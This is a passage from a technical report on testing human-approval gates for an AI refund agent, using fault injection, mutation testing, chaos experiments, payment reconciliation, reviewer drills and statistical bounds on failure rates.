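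An average also hides rare, serious failures. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Suresh Babu and Agrawal, 2026) compared ways of recovering from injected faults on 100 simulated tasks. The paper's own method completed 98.8% of the tasks, and plain retrying completed 94.5%. These scores are useful for choosing a recovery method, but they would be the same whether the failed tasks ended harmlessly or with an unapproved payment. A gate test should report every violation separately, and a single unapproved payment should fail the whole run.

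### How two agent benchmarks inject faults

Two benchmarks of agent reliability show how far existing tools can help test a gate. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on customer-service and general research tasks. They wrapped each tool in code that injects a fault with 20% probability. The most common faults were timeouts (30%), server errors (25%) and rate limits (20%), and the rest included network errors and incomplete, malformed or empty responses. They chose these types to reflect common production failures.

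According to the published pseudocode, the agent sees few of these faults. When the wrapper picks a fault, it first tries up to three times to recover by itself, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent receives an error only if all three attempts fail, so the share of calls with a visible fault is

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021, or about 2%.

In a task with ten tool calls, an agent would have about a 19% chance of encountering at least one visible fault. The score is the success rate with faults divided by the success rate without them, capped at 1. Most models scored close to the maximum. The low rate of visible faults may partly explain this, although Rabanser and colleagues don't say so. They caution that their changes to the environment cover only some of what agents encounter in practice.

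*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o on tasks such as booking flights and processing returns. In the runs with faults, the planned failure rate was 17.5% per tool call, and the agent had to retry failed calls itself. When timeouts were the only fault, the agents completed 98.75% of the tasks.

In both benchmarks, the wrapper simulates a timeout by returning an error instead of calling the tool. Retrying is therefore always safe, and an agent that repeats every failed call gets full marks. The same agent would pay the customer twice if the first payment had gone through despite the timeout.

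Gupta's oracle checks the final state, which is more reliable than reading the agent's answer. In the published example, the agent has to book the cheapest flight for a passenger. But the oracle only checks for a confirmed reservation on that flight, so the task would still count as a success if the agent also booked the more expensive one.

These are not mistakes, since neither benchmark was designed to test approval gates. To use such an injector on a gate, the shop would have to add faults that occur after the action has taken effect, and faults in the parts of the gate that the model never calls, such as the request database and the message to the manager. It would also need a simulated reviewer who can refuse or stay silent, and an oracle that counts every payment. The wrapper's own retries should be off, because they hide the errors that the gate's code has to handle.

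### Random faults and working backwards from handlers

Both benchmarks choose faults at random, which is inefficient for the single-fault plan. If each run picks one of the 228 cases at random, 228 runs cover about 63% of them. Covering every case takes about 1,370 runs on average, or nearly two hours, compared with 19 minutes for running each case once. If the injector picks some cases less often than others, covering them all takes even longer.

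A developer can also start from the code by listing every error handler in the gate, working out what would trigger each one, and writing a test that triggers it. In the failures that Yuan and colleagues traced, running a faulty handler once was often enough to expose its mistake. Working out what a handler could catch can expose a bug before any test runs. For example, if a refund step wraps LangGraph's `interrupt()` in a handler for every `Exception`, the handler could catch a database error, a network error or the pause itself.

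Handler-first testing can't reveal missing handlers, though, and these may be the more common problem in agent scaffolds. It also doesn't lead testers to faults that raise no exception, such as an approval message that arrives twice. The 228-case plan covers both because it starts from what can go wrong around the gate, whether or not the code handles it.

Random injection is useful when there are too many combinations to test them all. Running every combination of three faults would take 17 days, but the shop can run a random sample each night. Random delays can also produce an order of events that no developer would have thought of, such as an approval reaching the database just as a server restarts.

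A random failure is of little use if nobody can repeat it. Suresh Babu and Agrawal calculate each fault from a seed, a starting number that always produces the same sequence of random choices. If the shop logs the seed for every run, a developer can replay the faults from the night before and add the case to the permanent plan. A seed doesn't determine the order in which two servers act, so the test also has to control or record that order.

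A team can combine the three approaches, starting with the handlers because a gate has few of them and the mistakes in them are often simple. The 228 cases can then run whenever someone changes the gate or updates the agent toolkit, and random combinations can run overnight.

### Testing the tests with planted defects

If all 228 cases pass, the gate may be sound, or the tests may be too weak to detect its defects. Developers can distinguish the two by planting a known defect in the gate and checking whether any test fails. This is called mutation testing, and the share of planted defects that the tests catch is the mutation score.

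Xiong and colleagues did this for the ten agents, using standard tools that introduce defects by making small changes to the code. The tests caught 33.6% of the defects on average. For 38% of the defects, no test ran the changed code. For another 26%, a test ran the changed code but still passed, because its checks were too weak or the effect of the change never reached them. Code coverage alone would not have revealed this second group.

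The scores ranged from 4% for RD-Agent, a research agent, to 71% for the coding agent Kimi Code. Kimi Code's developers had built reusable test parts, including fake language models and local web servers that imitate real services. The shop's simulated manager and test payment service would serve the same purpose.

Standard tools change things like a comparison or a number. The shop can also plant the specific defects that cause gates to fail:

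| Planted defect | Case that should catch it | Expected violation |
|---|---|---|
| The code pays unless the decision is exactly "refuse" | Malformed answer in step 5 | Payment without approval |
| A broad handler catches the pause and carries on | Any case that uses the real pause | Payment without approval |
| The payment function doesn't check whether another server has claimed the approval | Two servers resume the run in step 6 | Two payments |
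| Each attempt creates a new idempotency key | Reply lost in step 7 | Two payments |
| Each attempt to store the request creates a new identifier | Reply lost in step 2 | Two requests to the manager |
| The retry code treats a refusal as an error | Any case with a refusal | A second request after the refusal |
| Nothing checks unfinished payments after a restart | Crash in step 8 | No recorded end |

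If the tests catch six of the seven injected faults, the mutation score is 86%, but the missed fault is more informative than the score. The developer should find out whether that fault fired, whether the changed code ran, and which check should have failed.

A test can also miss a planted defect because another safeguard prevents the harm. Suppose the payment function no longer checks whether another server has claimed the approval. Both servers send the refund with the same idempotency key, the provider recognises the repeat, and the customer is paid once. The test passes although one of the two protections is gone. If the provider later deletes the key, or the shop moves to another provider, the customer can be paid twice. To test each protection separately, the shop can set its test payment service to ignore keys while it tests the claim check, then remove the claim check while it tests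 the keys.

Past bugs are another good source of defects because developers really made them. Xiong and colleagues collected 250 old bugs from the agents' histories to evaluate HarnessTester, their program that uses a language model to write tests. Its tests caught 43 of them, while the best general-purpose test generator caught two. It also found 122 bugs in the agents' latest versions, of which developers had confirmed 69. A generator like this could help the shop write tests faster, but it missed most of the old bugs.

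Language models can also write the defects. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) compared defects written by a language model with defects generated by fixed rules, both in OpenStack, a system for running cloud services. In one example, the model rewrote the error handling for attaching a storage volume to a virtual machine. The attachment failed after the system had acknowledged the request, which left a volume that appeared attached but did not work. A gate with the same defect would show a refund as "executed" although the customer never got the money. A fixed rule that swaps one comparison for another would be unlikely to produce this defect.

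However, a model may change several things at once or replace too much of the original code. If a test then fails, the developer can't tell which change caused the failure. The shop should ask for one defect at a time and read each change before using it. It should also confirm that the altered gate still pays an approved refund when nothing else goes wrong, because any test would fail if the gate didn't work at all.

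## Fault experiments in running systems and what a clean result proves

The refund gate's 228 test cases run against a simulated manager, a simulated clock and a test version of the payment service. The live gate has a real approval page, current settings and a busy manager, any of which may behave differently than in the tests. Chaos engineering tests for such differences by injecting faults into the running system under controlled conditions.

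### How Netflix tests its live service

Netflix has long run a program called Chaos Monkey, which shuts down randomly chosen servers during working hours so that engineers design services to survive the loss. Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017), in *Chaos Engineering*, turn this practice into an experiment with four steps:

1. Define normal behaviour as something measurable.
2. Predict that it will continue both in a group of users who experience a fault and in a control group who don't.
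3. Inject the fault.
4. Look for a difference between the groups.

The measure should reflect what users experience, so Netflix counts how many people start a video each second. In one example, Netflix predicts that people can still start videos when the service that records where each viewer stopped watching fails. It then makes that service fail for a small random group and compares that group with the control group.

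Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues (2019), in *Automating chaos experiments in production*, describe the platform that runs such experiments. In their example, 1% of users experience the fault and another 1% serve as the control group. Several rules limit the damage:

- Experiments run only on weekdays from 9 to 5, when engineers can respond.
- All current experiments together may affect at most 5% of the traffic in any region.
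- The platform stops an experiment if too many users are having trouble. It gets new counts of video starts every second, because Netflix's main monitoring data is about five minutes old.
- No experiment runs while engineers are moving traffic out of a region with problems.

For each service that another one depends on, the platform can generate three experiments: an error, a delay just below the timeout, and a delay just above it. These experiments revealed several wrong timeouts and some services that were more critical than their owners had intended. In one experiment, a delay of about 900 milliseconds tied up all the threads available for a call, so the program temporarily stopped making the call and used a default response. The timeout was much longer than the call normally needed, so the solution was to shorten it. The paper doesn't report how many experiments ran or what share found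 a problem, so readers can't judge from it how productive the method is.

The team also found some inconsistent timeouts without any experiment, by displaying all the settings in one place. If the shop listed every timeout and retry limit for its gate, it would see that the scaffold times out after 60 seconds, while the manager needs six minutes.

Netflix's measure is a total over many users, so it barely changes if videos stop working on one rare type of television. This weakness matters more for an approval gate, so a gate experiment has to check every payment.

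### Choosing which faults to combine

A large system has too many combinations of faults to test them all. Lineage-driven fault injection, which Alvaro and two co-authors introduced in 2015, narrows them down by starting from a successful outcome and working back to what made it possible. Alvaro and Tymon explain in *Abstracting the Geniuses Away from Failure Testing* that a system tolerates a fault if it has another way to reach the same outcome. A useful experiment therefore blocks every known way at once.

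Suppose the gate notifies the manager by email, or by chat if email fails. It also uses a fraud-score service and a statistics service. These four services can fail in 15 combinations. In a run without faults, only the email server contributes to the delivery, so the first experiment takes it down. The gate switches to chat and the message arrives, which reveals a second route. The next experiment takes down both email and chat. If the manager gets no message, the tool has found the weakness in two experiments, without having to test failures of the fraud-score and statistics services.

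Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues (2016), in *Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale*, adapted the method to the requests that start the Netflix app. Trying every combination of faults would have taken roughly 2^100 experiments. Their version covered them in under 200 and found 11 critical failures, several of which needed more than one fault.

The shop would have to change the Netflix version before using it on a gate. To filter out chance errors, Netflix counted an experiment as finding a bug only if more than 75% of the affected requests failed. A gate that let half of its refunds through without approval would pass under that rule. Whittaker notes in a summary of the 2015 paper that the original method also leaves out reordered messages and recovery after a crash, both of which can break a gate.

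*Researching Microservice Resilience* (Meiklejohn, 2021) describes Filibuster, a Carnegie Mellon University tool that runs during development or in the automated checks before a release. The tool starts from an ordinary test and makes the calls between services fail, first one at a time and then in combination. The developer adds the expected result for each failure.

Meiklejohn's *Dynamic Reduction* (2021) uses a ride-sharing app to explain how Filibuster skips redundant tests. To show a driver's page, a central service calls a payments service, a workload service and an image service. The payments service calls an outside card processor. Filibuster tests the processor failing alone, and every combination of failures among the three services that the central service calls directly. It does not test the processor and the image service failing together, because the processor's failure can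 affect the central service only through the payments service's reply, and Filibuster has already tested each possible reply with a broken image service.

This cut the number of tests from 69 to 31 in a recreation of part of Audible's system. It removed only three of 1,606 tests in a recreation of Netflix's homepage, where one service calls many others directly.

The shortcut is valid only if services report failures as errors, results don't depend on earlier failures, and the test gives the same result each time. A gate can easily break these conditions. For example, an approval service might return a successful reply that contains "notified: false", and the effect of a retry depends on whether the first payment went through. The shop can use the shortcut for simple lookups such as order history, but should fully test combinations that involve approvals or payments.

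### An outage experiment on the refund gate

A live experiment may cause the harm it is meant to prevent. According to Google's *Emergency Response*, most of the company's deliberate failures go as planned, but sometimes the engineers' assumptions and the results are "worlds apart". Such a surprise could do more lasting harm at the shop, which may never recover a mistaken $4,000 refund, than at Netflix, where a viewer can press play again.

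The shop can avoid most of this risk by using harmless actions. It creates a few customer accounts of its own, places orders from them, and has the agent propose $600 refunds, above the $500 limit for unreviewed payments. If a refund then goes through without approval, the money only moves between the shop's own accounts.

The account number marks these refunds as tests. Only the fault injector, the monitoring program and the bookkeepers should have the list of test accounts. If the gate's code could recognise test refunds, it might treat them differently, and the experiment would reveal little about real ones.

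An experiment on an approval-service outage could look like this:

| Part | Plan |
|---|---|
| Normal behaviour | Every large refund has one matching approval, and 99% of approved refunds go out within ten minutes |
| Prediction | The gate pays no test refund during the outage; afterwards each request reaches a reviewer once, and each approved refund goes out once |
| Fault | For ten minutes, every call from a test run to the approval service fails |
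| Limits | Weekday mornings, test accounts only, never during a real outage |

Later experiments can make the service slow instead of unreachable. Alvaro and Tymon argue that unit tests can cover explicit errors and corrupted replies, but that delays are harder to test. They conjecture that injecting only delays at the boundaries between components could address most fault-tolerance bugs. If the scaffold waits ten seconds for confirmation that the service has stored a request, the shop can try delays of 9.5 and 10.5 seconds. With the longer delay, the service stores the request after the scaffold has stopped waiting, and a careless retry creates a second one.

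The experiment also needs a stop rule. A single unapproved or duplicate payment should end it immediately. Netflix had to set its error threshold much higher because one faulty device could distort the count, but an unapproved payment is always a real failure. Delays do need a threshold, such as stopping when any real customer's request takes 15 minutes longer than usual to reach the manager.

Missing data should stop the experiment too. At Netflix, Alvaro and colleagues found that some injected faults also disabled error reporting, so they treated a lack of data as a failure. The fault should expire after a minute unless the injector renews it, so the outage ends even if the injector crashes. Ending the fault may not stop a broken gate from letting refunds through, so the stop rule should also hold all large refunds until someone has investigated.

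If the experiments with test accounts succeed, the retailer can consider including 1% of real requests, or 20 of its 2,000 gated actions a day. If all 20 had to wait, they would cost $1,000 a day at the earlier made-up figure of $50 per held action. The retailer would learn how the gate handles the variety of real orders.

Alvaro and colleagues argue that live tests can be worthwhile even for a company with a good test environment, because they measure success as real users experience it. They add that the right balance will differ between companies. Many practitioners may be more cautious. Basiri and colleagues made live experiments one of their four principles in 2017, but *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of chaos engineering, found surprisingly few sources that covered them. For a gate that releases money, test accounts can provide most of the evidence. If the gate works,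 an outage of the approval service only delays a real refund. A lost payment reply could pay a real customer twice, so the shop should inject that fault only for test accounts.

### Matching every payment to an approval

Experiments cover only the faults that someone thought to inject, so the shop also needs an ongoing check. Every five minutes, a separate program can fetch the latest payments from the payment provider and look for an approval for each large refund. A refund passes if exactly one approval matches its customer and amount, the manager gave that approval before the deadline and before the refund was paid, and no other payment has used it.

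The program should read approvals from the approval page's own log, because a bug could make the gate's database show the wrong customer's refund as approved.

| Finding | Possible cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Payment without an approval | The gate failed open, or an employee paid by hand | Hold all large refunds and investigate |
| Two payments for one approval | A retry, or two servers resuming one run | Hold all large refunds and investigate |
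| Payment after a refusal or expiry | A late answer, or a retry that ignored the refusal | Hold all large refunds and investigate |
| Approval but no payment after an hour | A crash or a lost instruction | Alert an operator |
| No recorded end after eight days | A lost request | Alert an operator |

This check detects a bad payment only after the money has left. At 2,000 gated actions a day, about seven occur every five minutes, so if the gate started releasing everything, about seven payments would go out before the next check.

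The check can also break without anyone noticing, and then a month without alerts would prove nothing. Once a week, the shop can send $600 to one of its own accounts without an approval and confirm that the alert arrives.

### Drills with the reviewers

An outage also tests whether people know what to do. Google has run a disaster-testing programme called DiRT since 2006. It deliberately causes failures in business processes as well as technology, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. *(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) traces a similar programme at Meta back to 2012.

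Network Computing reported that in Google's first drill, only one person found the emergency communication plan and joined the conference call on time. In a follow-up, more people called than the line could hold. On a later call, someone put the conference on hold, and the others had to listen to hold music because they couldn't remove that caller. Software tests would not have revealed any of these problems.

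The shop can run a drill in which the approval page is down while an urgent test refund waits. The drill succeeds if the manager or a deputy finds the backup procedure, decides by phone, and has the decision recorded for that refund only. In another drill, the shop can give the manager a request they should refuse, for example because the shop has already sent a replacement. In a third, it can send the same request four times, as a faulty retry would, and count how many copies the manager approves.

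Drills may change how reviewers behave. A manager who expects one may read more carefully than usual, which makes the results look too good. The more serious risk is that a manager may mistake a real request for a drill and approve it without much thought.

The shop can reduce both effects by telling reviewers that drills happen throughout the year, but not when. It should make test requests look like real ones and tell reviewers to treat every request as real. The manager learns which requests were tests only after answering them. If drills never stop, any extra care becomes part of normal work, and the results describe the gate's actual operating conditions. If the shop ends the drills, it can no longer rely on those results. Two test requests a day among 60 real ones would take the reviewers only a few minutes.

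### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the shop's agents complete 10,000 ordinary runs without a gate failure. If a fault occurs in 0.2% of runs, only 20 of them take an exception path. The other 9,980 provide no evidence about how the gate behaves on such a path.

If the gate fails with probability *p* each time a run takes an exception path, and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 - *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

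*p* = 1 - 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large *n*, this is about 3/*n*.

| Evidence without a failure | Runs on an exception path | 95% upper bound on the failure rate there |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary runs | 20 | 14% |
| 300 runs with an injected fault | 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 runs with an injected fault | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 1.5 million ordinary runs | 3,000 | 0.1% |

So a gate that fails in 14% of runs with a fault would still have about a one in 20 chance of passing all 20. Across all ordinary runs, that would be only about three failures in 10,000, but faults cluster. A six-hour outage at the retailer puts 500 requests on an exception path at once, and a 14% failure rate could then mean 70 unapproved payments. At a 0.1% failure rate, the retailer would expect one unapproved payment for every two such outages.

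At 2,000 runs a day, 1.5 million ordinary runs would take just over two years. Injecting faults into 100 runs a day produces the same number of exception-path runs, about 3,000, in a month. People can't answer all of the resulting approval requests, since 3,000 answers at two minutes each would take 100 hours. A program can answer most of them if its permissions cover only the test accounts.

If one of the 3,000 runs fails, the shop should fix the cause and start counting again, because the earlier runs tested the gate before the fix. The same formula applies to reviewers. A manager who refuses 20 out of 20 faulty test requests might still approve up to 14% of faulty requests in the long run.

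The bound assumes the runs are independent. Suppose the 3,000 runs come from 30 simulated outages with 100 runs each, and all the runs in an outage succeed or fail together. The shop then has only 30 independent results, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 9.5%. In the extreme case, replaying a recorded tool call with the same fault and timing gives the same result every time, so 3,000 repetitions prove no more than one.

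Runs with a live model vary more. Rabanser and colleagues found differences between repeated runs even with the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, set to zero. But the runs may still share causes of failure, and Gupta notes that their results often aren't independent. The shop should therefore vary the amounts, timing and order of events, and count outages instead of runs when many runs share one outage.

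The injected faults also have to resemble real ones. Suppose lost replies make up half of the faults in production but only 5% of the injected ones, or 150 runs. Even with no failures in those 150 runs, the gate could still fail on up to 2% of lost replies. The bound for the real mix of faults is then about 1%, ten times the figure in the table. The experiment gives no bound for types of fault that nobody injected.

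Netflix ran into this problem. In one experiment, a service returned errors and the rest of the system coped. In a real incident, none of that service's servers appeared in the directory that other services use to find them. The experiment had not covered this case because the fault injector could cause only one type of error at each point. The shop can use its incident records to choose a realistic mix of faults, and should report a separate bound for each type of fault.

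The bound holds only if the shop detects every failure. If its check detects only half of the unapproved payments, 3,000 clean runs give a bound of 0.2% instead of 0.1%.

### When to repeat the tests

An update can invalidate old results. Basiri and colleagues wrote in 2017 that confidence in past experiments "decreases over time", because engineers keep changing the system. Netflix therefore ran Chaos Monkey continuously on weekdays and simulated the loss of an entire region once a month. Rabanser and colleagues warn that a different scaffold could change an agent's reliability considerably, and recommend retesting agents at regular intervals.

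But some test results still hold after an update. If the payment function itself checks for approval, a new model doesn't change that check. Tests with recorded tool calls remain useful as long as the new model's calls have the same form. However, the new model may react differently to a refusal, describe cases differently to the manager, or propose more refunds than the reviewers can handle.

| Change | What to repeat |
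|---|---|
| Gate code, agent toolkit or their settings | All pre-release tests, then the outage experiment with test accounts; the count of clean runs starts again |
| Model or prompt | Live-model tests of refusals and outages, with newly recorded tool calls |
| Payment provider | All tests of the payment and its recording, and the test of the alert |
| Approval page or reviewers | A drill, including the backup procedure |
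| No known change | The outage experiment every week, and a reviewer drill every month |

The weekly and monthly intervals are only a starting point, and a shop that updates its scaffold every day will need shorter ones. At five seconds per run, restarting the count and doing 3,000 runs in the test environment takes just over four hours, so the shop can repeat them overnight before each release. It can then use a few dozen runs with test accounts to check whether the live settings produce the same results.

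The last row of the table is needed because the shop doesn't control everything its gate depends on. A payment provider may start keeping idempotency keys for less time, or a mail service may start marking approval requests as spam. Neither change would appear in the shop's release notes.
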